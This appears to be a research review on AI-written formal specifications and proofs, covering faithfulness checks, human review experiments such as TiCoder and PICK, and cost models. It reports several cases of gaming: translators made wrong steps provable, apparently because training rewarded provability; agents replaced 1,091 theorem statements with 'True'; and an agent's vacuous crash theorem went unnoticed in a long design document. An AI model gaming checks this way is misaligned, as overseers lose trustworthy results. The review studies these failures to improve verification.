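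Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed translations of 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, the only grader, approved 83.3% for each. A closer review of the 54 translations GPT-5.2 rejected found four real errors, and most of the other rejections were GPT-5.2's mistakes. The evidence is limited because Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, nobody reviewed the translations GPT-5.2 approved, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, current models probably fail far less often on problems of this kind than the older failure rates suggest.

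### Impossible assumptions

A specification with strong postconditions can still guarantee nothing if no input satisfies its precondition. Suppose a request asks for the largest of several different numbers, and a model adds this line to the original `Largest` method:

```
requires forall j, k :: 0 <= j < |a| && 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[j] != a[k]
```

The line seems intended to require that all the numbers be different, but the model left out the condition that `j` and `k` be different positions. When both are 0, the line requires `a[0]` to differ from itself, so no non-empty list can satisfy it. As with `assume(false)`, Dafny would accept a body that always returned `a[0]`, even with both of the original postconditions in place.

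*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case like this in mathematics. The benchmark took a correct step of reasoning about a number *x* with 3ˣ = 5 and made it wrong by changing the value 45 to 51. A faithful translation into Lean would also be wrong. Kimina, a model trained for such translations, instead made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption became impossible and the false conclusion became provable. When Kimina translated the original step, it correctly made *x* a real number.

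The benchmark applies the same procedure to 12,784 steps of reasoning. A model changes each correct step to make it wrong, a translator turns both versions into Lean, and a prover tries to prove or disprove each translation. If the prover proves the translation of a wrong step, the translator almost certainly changed the step's meaning. This method can miss errors, but it doesn't rely on another model to judge whether the translation is faithful.

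All four specialized translators in the study often turned wrong steps into provable statements. The ones that translated correct steps best were also the most likely to do this. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the specialized models learned to do this in training, which rewarded statements that Lean could prove.

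Training a model to write both specifications and programs could create the same incentive if the reward depended only on verification. Ma and colleagues' reinforcement learning system penalized any change to the specification, but this protection works only if somebody supplies the specification first.

A computer can often detect an impossible assumption without any information about the request. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it did not depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. For a Dafny program, the equivalent would be to replace the postconditions with `ensures false`. The check was a response to a theorem about a special function. An earlier review had translated that theorem back into English and judged it faithful,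 although its assumptions could not all hold.

Such a check would catch the faulty line in `Largest` but miss `requires |a| == 1`, because that precondition can be satisfied, even though it is far too narrow. Most faulty specifications constrain the program too weakly, and completely empty ones seem to be rare. Of the accepted specifications in VerusEval, only about 1.5% had an impossible precondition or a postcondition that was always true.

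### Reading the specification back

A model can look for missing requirements by comparing the specification with the request. But if it has just read "sort this list", it may mistake a specification that only requires the output to be in order for one that requires sorting. An empty list would satisfy that specification for any input. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reduces this bias by splitting the task between two models. One translates the specification into English without access to the request, and the other compares the translation with the request without access to the specification.

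In one example, the user asked for a program to remove the front element of an array. The specification contained the line `ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`, which keeps everything except the last element. The translating model, which had not been given the request, described the line that way, and the comparing model then detected that the program removed the last element instead of the first.

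Amster and colleagues tested this method on 362 pairs of requests and Dafny specifications, about half of them mismatched. Every mismatched specification had a program that verified against it. The score averages the share of good specifications approved and the share of mismatched ones caught. A single model that saw both texts scored 84.0. Advice on which differences to ignore and which to look for raised this to 88.9, and dividing the work raised it to 93.1. In a variant where the comparing model also saw the specification, the translation helped stronger models less and barely helped the strongest one.

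How much safety this adds depends on how often the specifications are wrong. On the Dafny pairs, the method approved 91.7% of the good specifications and 5.5% of the mismatched ones. Suppose a pipeline keeps writing new specifications until one passes. If 20% of the specifications it writes are wrong, about 1.5% of those it accepts will be wrong. On harder requests, where 80% might be wrong, about 19% of the accepted specifications will be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to retrying against imperfect tests.

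These estimates are probably optimistic, because most of the mismatches in the test set came from deliberate edits, and models' own mistakes may be harder to spot. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own faulty specifications in a single step, it approved 49 of 191, or 26%. At that rate, the 1.5% in the easier case would become about 6.5%.

False alarms become more common, relative to real errors, as models improve. Zhang and colleagues consider a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and misses 10% of bad ones. If 30% of the translations are bad, 79% of the rejections are justified, but if 1% are bad, only 8% are justified. An automatic pipeline can try again after a false alarm, but it may then replace a good specification with a worse one that happens to pass.

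### Listing the requirements first

CodeNova, the fully automatic pipeline from *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, tries to prevent mistakes in the specification, while the remedies described so far look for them after it is finished. The model first lists the requirements in the request, including which inputs are allowed, what the result must be, and what the program may change in memory. It then translates the list into a formal specification, compares the specification with the list and the request, and adds anything missing. After that, the specification does not change while the model writes and repairs the code.

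The accompanying benchmark covers C, Java, Rust and Python. Its creators wrote requirements for each problem by hand, and the scoring program uses a solver to check whether the generated specification implies each one. The table shows averages over four models and four languages.

| | Requirements covered | Programs verified | Verified, with every requirement covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 71.6% | 71.0% | 44.1% |
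| With a list of requirements | 77.6% | 65.6% | 45.6% |
| With a list and code repair (CodeNova) | 77.6% | 75.7% | 49.1% |

Listing the requirements improved coverage for every model in every language. It also reduced the number of verified programs, probably because a fuller specification is harder to prove. With the list, Kimi-K2.7-Code covered more of the requirements in Rust, but its verified programs fell from 91 to 60 out of 100. The better specifications would therefore look worse to a developer who checked only the acceptance rate.

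Repair more than made up for the loss, but the gain in safety was small. The specifications covered every requirement in 62% of the verified programs from direct generation and 65% of those from CodeNova. Both figures may be slightly low, because the scoring program gives no credit for a requirement if it cannot interpret how the model expressed it.

The results also varied greatly by language. With Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model in the test, 85 of 90 verified Python programs had complete specifications, but only 31 of 77 verified C programs did. A C specification must cover details that a request rarely mentions, such as which pointers are valid and which parts of memory must stay unchanged. A model that bases its list of requirements on the request can easily omit these details, and checking the specification against that list will not reveal the omission.

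Repairing the code cannot correct such an omission either. When DeepSeek V3.2 wrote C programs without a list, repair raised the number that verified from 34 to 60 out of 100, but the number that also covered every requirement rose only from 8 to 11. The rest would have needed someone or something that knew what was missing, such as a person approving the specification, to step in before the code was written.

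## Whether people catch what the machine misses

Having a person approve a specification makes the result safer only if that person notices when it is wrong. In the most direct experiment so far, programmers who read specifications missed about half of the wrong ones. People do better when they answer a tool's small questions about examples, though they still make many mistakes.

### Reading a specification

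In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, to judge whether postconditions from an older GPT model were correct. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a plain-language description and a postcondition.

Participants recognized 74% of the correct postconditions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, and was no higher when they were right. Neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted accuracy.

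One function returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. This was the incorrect postcondition, where `ret` is the result:

```
ret == sorted([value for value in l1
               if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The postcondition looks reasonable, but it rejects some correct results. If `l1` is [1, 1, 2] and `l2` is [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the expression after `==` gives [1, 1]. The postcondition would also accept a program that always returned an empty list, because when `ret` is empty, no value appears in it exactly once, so the expression is empty too. Only 10% of the participants who saw the postcondition recognized that it was wrong.

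At the average rates in this experiment, approval removes few errors. If 20% of specifications are wrong, and a reviewer approves 74% of the good ones and 51% of the bad ones, about 15% of the approved specifications will be wrong. On the same assumption, the two-model comparison of Amster and colleagues would leave about 1.5% wrong. This contrast is somewhat unfair to people, because the models mostly had to find deliberate edits, while Kaufman and colleagues used errors that a model had made naturally and left out trivial postconditions.

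A postcondition counted as incorrect if it rejected any correct result, which is less dangerous than being too weak to reject wrong ones. Kaufman and colleagues also had participants rate how completely each postcondition described its function, and compared the ratings with the share of bugs it could detect. The correlation was positive but weak (0.18), so participants had some sense of which postconditions were stronger, but not a reliable one.

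English explanations of the postconditions did not improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out one of the conditions, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% when they had no explanation. That difference could be due to chance, but participants were significantly less accurate with incomplete explanations than with exact ones, and incomplete explanations made them more confident than they were with no explanation. This is a problem for any system in which people approve an English translation of the specification.

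Ten other programmers did similar tasks while thinking aloud. When they judged a postcondition wrong, they had usually worked through an example on which it failed, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. A programmer who suspects nothing may never look for the example that would reveal the error.

Careful experts can catch errors that machine checks miss. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one author compared 300 Lean reference specifications with their descriptions, one component at a time and without help from a model, and recorded an error only after finding a test case that exposed it. This review found 21 wrong specifications, and an attempted proof found one more. Nine of the wrong specifications already had a completed proof that had not revealed the mistake. It is unknown how many errors both methods missed. Expert reviewers also missed the 23 faulty problems in VERINA.

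### Over-reliance in code review

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If some uncertainty remained, 44% would block a change written by AI, compared with 19% for one written by a human.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed code change. Labelling the change as AI-written had no detectable effect on their decisions, but they accepted incorrect changes more often when the code was complex. This weakens the case for human review in the third arrangement, because complex code is where review would be most valuable.

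Comments can also make people more willing to use code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers AI-generated solutions to a programming problem, with or without AI-generated comments. The comments affected how much of the solution the programmers adopted, whatever their expertise.

Giving reviewers a model's opinion does not reliably solve the problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received model-written reviews. The reviews redirected the developers' attention, so they found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

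*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The research suggests that explanations can increase this bias, but that they reduce it when checking an answer is easy compared with solving the problem. For most people, checking one example is much easier than checking a formula or a whole program.

### TiCoder: questions that separate programs

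TiCoder builds on this difference. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tested it in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), using models that are now several generations old. One request was for a function that checks whether a string contains "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The user means exactly two sequences, but the request doesn't specify the number.

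The model writes many candidate programs and many tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. Each test splits the programs into those that pass and those that fail, and its score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. A test that splits 100 programs 50–50 scores 1, a 10–90 split scores 0.11, and a test that all the programs pass or all fail scores 0.

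Here, TiCoder might ask the user whether the function should return true for `aa_bb_cc`. If the user says no, TiCoder drops every program that returns true for that string and asks another question. If a question splits the programs evenly, either answer removes half of them, so five such questions would reduce 100 programs to about three. At the end, TiCoder ranks the remaining programs by how many of the model's tests they pass.

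The highest-scoring question TiCoder puts to the user is sometimes useless. In a task about the ratio of zeros to non-zeros in a list, the top test used an empty list, for which the ratio is undefined. The user can say so, but TiCoder can't use that answer to decide which programs to drop.

#### The study with programmers

Fifteen programmers from industry and universities each completed three tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each. In every task, the assistant had five candidate programs, four of them wrong. One version showed all five immediately. Another began by asking two yes-or-no questions about tests, and the third began by asking the user to type the expected output for the same inputs. Participants then had to find the correct program and could run the code.

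| | No questions | Yes-or-no questions | User types the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The improvement in correctness was statistically significant only for yes-or-no questions. Both kinds of question significantly reduced mental load, but the differences in time could be due to chance.

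Eliminating candidate programs cannot explain all of the improvement. After two right answers, three or four programs remained, so a random guess would have succeeded 25% to 33% of the time, up from 20%. The tests probably produced most of the gain by making the task clearer. One task asked for the largest product of an "increasing contiguous subsequence", and participants without tests had trouble saying what confused them until they made up an example.

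Another task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 for the list [1, 2, 4, 6] agreed that it was right. When participants had to type the answer themselves, half wrote 3. The study did not test whether people would reject a proposed answer of 3, which is the kind of mistake a reviewer needs to catch. Participants did reject some more obvious errors.

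The conditions were also favourable, because a correct program was always among the five and the researchers had chosen tests that would eliminate one or two wrong programs. With only 15 people, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

#### The simulation

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on 591 short Python problems with a simulated user. They measured pass@1, which here is the share of problems for which the top-ranked program passes hidden tests. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 45.97 percentage points within five interactions. The average calculated from the paper's results for individual models is lower, at about 33.5 points when the user corrects wrong outputs and 26 points when the user answers only yes or no. The three GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chat models, which had the highest starting scores, gained 16 to 22 points when the user corrected outputs.

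The simulated user took its answers from a reference solution, so it never made a mistake. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on what real users could achieve. A single wrong answer makes TiCoder drop every correct program. If a person answered each question correctly 90% of the time and the errors were independent, all five answers would be right only 59% of the time.

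The simulation also left little room for better questions to improve the results. One GPT-4 model's score rose from 67.1% to 85.8% on the larger set of problems, and it had written a correct program within 100 attempts for only 87.4% of them. Current models solve most such problems on the first attempt, so the gain today would be smaller, except where the request is ambiguous.

### PICK: questions that separate formal expressions

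Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, apply a similar idea to formal notations. They give several reasons why people approve wrong outputs. The expression may be too complicated to read, or the person may just want to finish. People may also misunderstand the notation in the same way as the model, which may have learned the mistake from people. Some requests have no single right answer. For example, people disagree about which countries a pattern for the countries of North America should match.

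Their tool, PICK, works with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. In one problem, words must contain only the letters *a* and *b*, have at least two letters, and have a *b* in every even position. Two of the candidates were:

```
((a|b)b)+(a|b)?
((a|b)b)+
```

Here `(a|b)` means either letter, `+` means one or more times, and `?` marks an optional part. The first pattern is correct. The second looks similar but accepts only words of even length. For example, `aba` fits the description, but only the first pattern accepts it.

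TiCoder depends on the model to write a test that separates the programs, but PICK can calculate a separating example. For any two regular expressions *A* and *B*, a computer can work out the set of strings that *A* accepts and *B* rejects, and choose one. It can also tell when the two expressions accept the same strings, in which case the user doesn't need to choose between them.

PICK shows two examples at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each one or marks it as unsure. Every answer counts for or against all the candidates. A candidate normally drops out after two votes against it, so one wrong answer does not eliminate the right pattern. To win, it also needs votes in its favour, which come only from examples the user accepts. If every candidate drops out, the user learns that either the candidates or the request had a problem.

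The experiments used crowdworkers with programming experience, 50 in each group. One group chose from a list of candidates without help. The other two used PICK, one with the list visible and one with it hidden. Participants worked on regular expressions and access-control policies, which are rules about who may view or change what.

| Problem | List only | PICK, list visible | PICK, list hidden |
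|---|---|---|---|
| Words of *a* and *b* | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People were more accurate with PICK on every problem, although the differences for variable names and the technology policy could be due to chance. In the group that had only the list, 19 of the 50 people chose the even-length pattern for the first problem. Thirteen people in that group used regular expressions regularly, and none of them got both that problem and the dates right.

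The result for dates may overstate PICK's benefit. On the access-control problems, PICK's users were two to four times as likely as the others to eliminate every candidate, even though one was correct. The same tendency would have raised their score on dates, where eliminating every candidate was the right answer. Wrongly rejecting them all is a fairly safe mistake, though, because the user has to start again, whereas someone who picks a policy that is slightly too broad may not discover the error until the wrong person has gained access.

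Prasad and colleagues also tested 50 people on linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "whenever the red light is on, the blue light will be on then or later". They needed no knowledge of the notation and got 56% of the problems right with PICK. In two earlier studies, people trained in the notation scored 43% and 44% on the same problems. The comparison favors PICK because the trained people had to write their own formulas, while PICK's users chose from a set that always contained a correct one. PICK users who reached the right formula typically judged 8 to 16 examples per problem.

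### Better questions about specifications

The same approach could help people approve Dafny specifications. Suppose a model writes two specifications for the `Largest` method, and one omits the condition that `m` is in the list. That specification would accept 9 as the answer for [5, 3, 7]. An automatic test can use this wrong output to expose the omission, and a person can be asked whether the same output is acceptable. Anyone who understands the request can say no, which eliminates the weak specification.

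PICK's exact method does not work for Dafny specifications, because no algorithm can compare every possible pair of them. But a tool could search for examples that separate them by evaluating the specifications on particular values, as TiCoder does with programs. If every candidate omits the same requirement, the search will not reveal the omission, because the candidates do not differ on it. Prasad and colleagues suggest getting candidates from different models and adding versions altered to include known human mistakes. Deliberately weakened specifications could serve the same purpose in Dafny.

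The question should also not suggest an answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they decide before seeing it. Having users type the output makes them decide first, but TiCoder's participants made more mistakes that way. As a compromise, PICK shows an example without indicating whether the model classifies it as acceptable.

Information that a verifier has checked is safer to show people than a model's own explanation. In a study for *Viverra* (2026), crowdworkers answered questions about C programs more accurately and quickly when the code included verified assertions. But each question was about a fact stated in one of the assertions, so the study did not test whether people notice when an important assertion is missing.

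No published experiment appears to have tested how well people judge proofs written by models. *SaltBench* (2026) measured whether Lean code was understandable, but used another model as the reader. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes a comprehension test for formal specifications, including one with a deliberately wrong clause, but had no results by November 2026. This lack of evidence matters little for an accepted proof as long as the verifier is sound. It matters more for the definitions around the proof, where Dodds found the agent's worst mistakes.

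The experiments also don't test Lahiri's main argument for human approval, that the person who made the request knows what it meant. TiCoder's participants, PICK's crowdworkers and the programmers Kaufman and colleagues recruited all judged results against a description someone else had written. People checking their own requests might do better on questions about examples, because they wouldn't have to interpret the description first, but knowing what they wanted would help them less with a formula they can't read.

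## Labour and computing costs

Reviewers miss many errors, but a review that catches only half of them may still be worth paying for. Its value depends on how long it takes, how much damage a fault would do, and how much of the verification can now be automated.

### Costs before language models

The two best-known verified systems from before language models are the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert.

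The 20 person-years that Kleppmann cites for seL4 went into its 200,000 lines of proof alone. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the total at about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and programming. The proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, leaving out the code that starts the machine. About nine of the 20 person-years went into proof tools and libraries, and the team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about six person-years.

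Writing the top-level specification took only about four person-months, which supports Kleppmann's claim that specifications take far less work than proofs did. But during the first stage of the proof, the team made about 300 changes to that specification and 200 to a more detailed one. About half of these changes dealt with bugs.

Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reports that CompCert took 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years of work. The compiler accounts for 14% of those lines (about 5,900), definitions of the programming languages for 10%, and the proof for 76% (about 32,000). There are therefore between five and six lines of proof for each line of compiler.

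Other accounts give different figures. Brun and colleagues cite 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of compiler, but the 42,000 lines were the whole early project, including its proof. The Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* gives about 100,000 lines for program and proof together by 2018, after six person-years of work.

### What agents have taken over

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The project took 102 days, including building a new proof framework. Even if both researchers had worked eight hours every day, they would have spent about 15 minutes per line of code, compared with half a day per line for the seL4 kernel. They sent the agents 6,058 prompts and paid less than $3,000 for subscriptions, plus the cost of cloud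 machines.

The two proofs cover different things, so this is only a rough comparison. The xv6 proof covers the compiled machine code, which the original seL4 proof did not. But it doesn't show that the system will ever respond, whereas the seL4 team proved that every call to the kernel finishes.

The xv6 proof has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for each line of code, which is ten times the ratio for seL4. It is this long partly because the agents often made proofs faster to check by spelling out each step instead of using commands that search for a proof. People would find such proofs tedious to write, but the agents wrote these, so the number of lines is no longer a good measure of human effort.

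*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one expert and a large number of agents translated the core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The Rocq version of that core had grown to 149,038 lines. Of the expert's 1,071 messages, 951 were about organizing the work and 117 reviewed or discussed technical content. The other three suggested a technical solution, and an agent had to correct one of those. But the original developers had already decided what to prove and found a way to prove it, so a new compiler would need more human direction.

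The agents used at least 83.5 billion tokens, most of them text that they read repeatedly. Wang and colleagues do not give a price, but the tokens would cost about $43,000 at the 2025 prices of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, assuming that repeated input is charged at a tenth of the normal price. Six 40-hour weeks of the expert's time would cost $24,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, so computing can cost more than labour in a project like this.

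About 59% of the tokens went into checking and repairing the translated definitions and theorem statements before the main proof work began. The first check found 1,091 theorems whose statements the agents had replaced with `True`, which is trivial to prove. Eleven rounds of checks followed the translation, but the third was the last to find an error with wide consequences. Wang and colleagues might have saved money by stopping earlier, although they couldn't have known that then.

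*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how someone who had never used a language model for proofs spent five days on a compiler proof with Claude Code. The person wrote 114 prompts, and the sessions were active for about 63 hours, but nobody recorded how many of those hours the person spent working.

Agents have taken over most of the work of writing proofs. People still have to decide what the system should do, approve the specification, and choose what to assume about the environment the program runs in. For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan and were heavily involved in the specifications. Their prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper. They also needed a model of memory, devices and power failures, because the existing processor model did not include them.

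Agents can also write the model of the environment, but someone or something has to check it. In the project behind *SafeJIT* (2026), a verified engine that compiles programs while they run, the same agent wrote the proofs and the model of the process, and two bugs in the model went unnoticed. Asking a different agent to try to refute the claim being proved was cheap and effective.

### The price of a proof

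*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) presents VeruSyn, a method for training a small model to write Verus proofs. It addresses the lack of training examples, which are scarce because the code of almost every public system verified in Verus totals fewer than 200,000 lines.

VeruSyn generates its own training data. A model writes Rust programs with specifications and proofs, Verus rejects the invalid ones, and the rest are used to train a better model, which writes more. Experts supplied nearly 1,000 seed programs so that the examples would cover all the main features of Verus. The process produced 6.9 million verified programs. The researchers then added 4,557 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 working through proofs, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on all the data.

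The trained model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each attempted 560 proof tasks from six real Rust systems, with the code and specification supplied. For each task, a model made 100 attempts and, if all failed, up to 500 repairs using the error messages from Verus. The last column shows the cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved.

| | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
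| VeruSyn model, no repair | 39% | $0.17 | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no repair | 46% | $8.04 | $17.48 |
| VeruSyn model, with repair | 49% | $0.61 | $1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with repair | 54% | $39.24 | $72.67 |

When both models used repair, the small model solved nearly as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than 2% of the price. It solved more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without repair, at a thirteenth of the cost. Repair raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost by $31.20 per task and its success rate by eight percentage points, so each additional proof cost about $390.

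Because Verus rejects invalid proofs, a pipeline could safely try the small model first and pay for a stronger one only on the tasks the small model fails.

These prices leave out the cost of creating the small model. Training took about 50 hours on 32 processors, or 1,600 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that is $4,800, which the savings would repay after about 125 tasks. The full cost is higher because it includes the experts' time and the generation of 43 million candidate programs. The small model also depended on the expensive one, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replacing Claude's records with those of a weaker model, o4-mini, reduced the success rate from 49% to 22%.

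Training data can cost much less for easier tasks. According to the Dafny blog, a set of synthetic programs for training dafny-annotator cost $10. Adding it to the existing training data raised one small model's success rate at restoring proof hints from 20.5% to 50.6%.

Newer agents are probably better value than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in either row, because both models in the comparison worked without agent tools. In October 2026, for example, the median proof in the VeriContest experiments cost about a dollar, though those programs were smaller.

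Large proofs also take computing power to check. Some single proofs in *SafeJIT* took tens of minutes of processor time, and several agents checking their work at once reached the limits of a 128-core machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich regularly had agents look for ways to check the xv6 proofs faster, since every agent had to wait for the results.

### More output to review

When code takes less work to write, people have more of it to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The code was ordinary software without formal proofs.

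The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, though AI did not necessarily cause all of this increase. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month, and their main estimate was an increase of 46%. The pull requests did not get smaller, so developers had not just split their work into more pieces.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

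The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but a weak measure of safety, because developers undo a change only if someone notices a problem and decides that removing the change is the best solution. He et al. had no data on failures in use or on how hard the code was to maintain.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. The higher figure is about $19 per pull request, which would pay for less than 12 minutes of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour. Review can therefore easily cost more than the tool.

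Open-source projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in AI projects on GitHub, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those with such signs, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally rather than pull requests.

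Formal verification could reduce the burden of review because, as *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) notes, reviewers can read the short theorem statements and definitions instead of the proofs. But agents also produce plans and progress notes, and important facts can get lost in them. Near the end of the xv6 project, the researchers asked an agent whether the work was complete. It answered that the theorem about surviving crashes was still vacuous because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had written this in a design document, but the document had grown long and detailed over weeks of work, and the researchers had not read all of it.

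### Keeping proofs up to date

When verified software changes, its proofs must be updated. The seL4 team found that the effort depended much more on what a change affected than on its size. One new system call took a day to design and program and less than a week to verify. Another change altered less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, which took about a person-year to repair. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) later described the seL4 proof as the only formal proof of its scale that people had kept current for almost a decade as the software evolved.

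Agents greatly reduce the labour of repairing proofs after code changes. The xv6 proof refers to the exact machine code, so even a small edit can change addresses and instructions throughout the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human experts would want to repair the proofs after every such edit. Agents repaired them within several hours each time and wrote scripts to make later repairs easier.

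Proofs can break even when a program's behaviour stays the same. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested Lean proofs after refactoring, which changes how code is written but not what it does. Some proofs failed because they relied on details of the old code. Many of these could be repaired by changing one name, so the number of broken proofs is a poor measure of the work needed to repair them.

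Another way to save work is to avoid proving the part that changes most. For one difficult step in CompCert, Leroy left the code unverified and proved a small checker correct instead. The checker examines each result and stops the compiler if the result is wrong. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), a coding agent wrote compiler optimizations both ways. When the agent had to prove the optimizations themselves, the proofs took most of the effort. With a verified checker, it could add an optimization without a new proof unless the checker also had to change.

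During maintenance, approving specifications takes less labour than working on the code and proof by hand. If a change leaves the specification unchanged, nobody has to approve the specification again, and agents can repair the proof. Someone who wants to understand every version of the code and proof has to study them again after each change.

### When human work pays for itself

A simple model can compare the three arrangements:

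```
expected cost = wage × hours + computing + p × L
```

Here *p* is the probability that the finished program contains an undetected fault, and *L* is the loss the fault would cause. Every input in the following example is an assumption. Labour costs $100 an hour, and the table omits computing costs because they are the same in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Hours | *p* | Cost if *L* is $5,000 | Cost if *L* is $50,000 | Cost if *L* is $1 million |
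|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | 0 | 12% | $600 | $6,000 | $120,000 |
| Person approves the specification | 8 | 5% | $1,050 | $3,300 | $50,800 |
| Person also refines code and proof | 78 | 2% | $7,900 | $8,800 | $27,800 |

Eight hours of specification review cost $800 and lower the probability of a fault by seven percentage points, so they pay off when the loss from a fault, *L*, is more than about $11,400 ($800 / 0.07). The 70 further hours cost $7,000 and lower the probability by three points, so they pay off when *L* is more than about $233,000.

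When a failure would cost between $78,000 and $233,000, reviewing only the specification is cheaper than either full automation or the most labour-intensive option. Comparing only those two would be misleading, because the 78 hours of labour cost $7,800 and remove ten percentage points of risk, and so seem worthwhile whenever a failure would cost more than $78,000.

*L* should be the average loss, which rare disasters can dominate. If 99% of faults cost $1,000 and 1% cost $10 million, the average is about $101,000, and specification review is easily worth its price. The result also depends on who bears the loss. A company that bears only a tenth of it would have no financial reason to pay for the review until the total loss exceeded about $114,000, though users might want the review at about $11,400.

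#### Which inputs have evidence behind them

The evidence is best for computing costs. Researchers have recorded prices or token counts for individual proofs and some large projects, but prices change quickly and published totals often leave out part of the computing.

The evidence on hours is weaker. Most reports give calendar days, the number of prompts or session length, not the hours a person worked. They also describe single projects, so they don't show how long the same program would have taken under another arrangement. The 70-hour figure for refinement may be too high. If 20 hours gave the same benefit, refinement would pay off above about $67,000.

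A 12% probability of a fault in a fully automatic pipeline is close to the rate in one of Vempaty and colleagues' experiments, where 11.48% of verified programs failed hidden tests. The tasks were simple, and some of the failures may have had other causes.

The drop from 12% to 5% means that review removes 58% of the faults. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers recognized 49% of incorrect postconditions. If review removed 49% of the faults, *p* would fall to about 6%, and the review would pay off above about $13,600 instead of $11,400. The participants also rejected 26% of the correct postconditions. The model leaves out the time wasted on such false alarms and assumes that someone corrects every fault a reviewer finds.

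The drop in *p* from 5% to 2% has the least support. The benefit must come from noticing problems with the specification, the definitions or the program's behaviour during refinement. If refinement lowered *p* only to 4%, it would pay off above $700,000. No published study appears to have measured this drop by giving the same requests to all three arrangements and counting the faults that remained.

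## How each approach fares on complex programs

Most of the benchmark programs behind the success rates given so far fit on a page. At best, P³ solved 77.2% of the short problems in VERINA but only 22.2% of the tasks from real software libraries. Larger programs need harder proofs, which can often be found with more computing. They also require someone to make more decisions about what the code should do, and extra computing does not settle those.

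### What changes as a program grows

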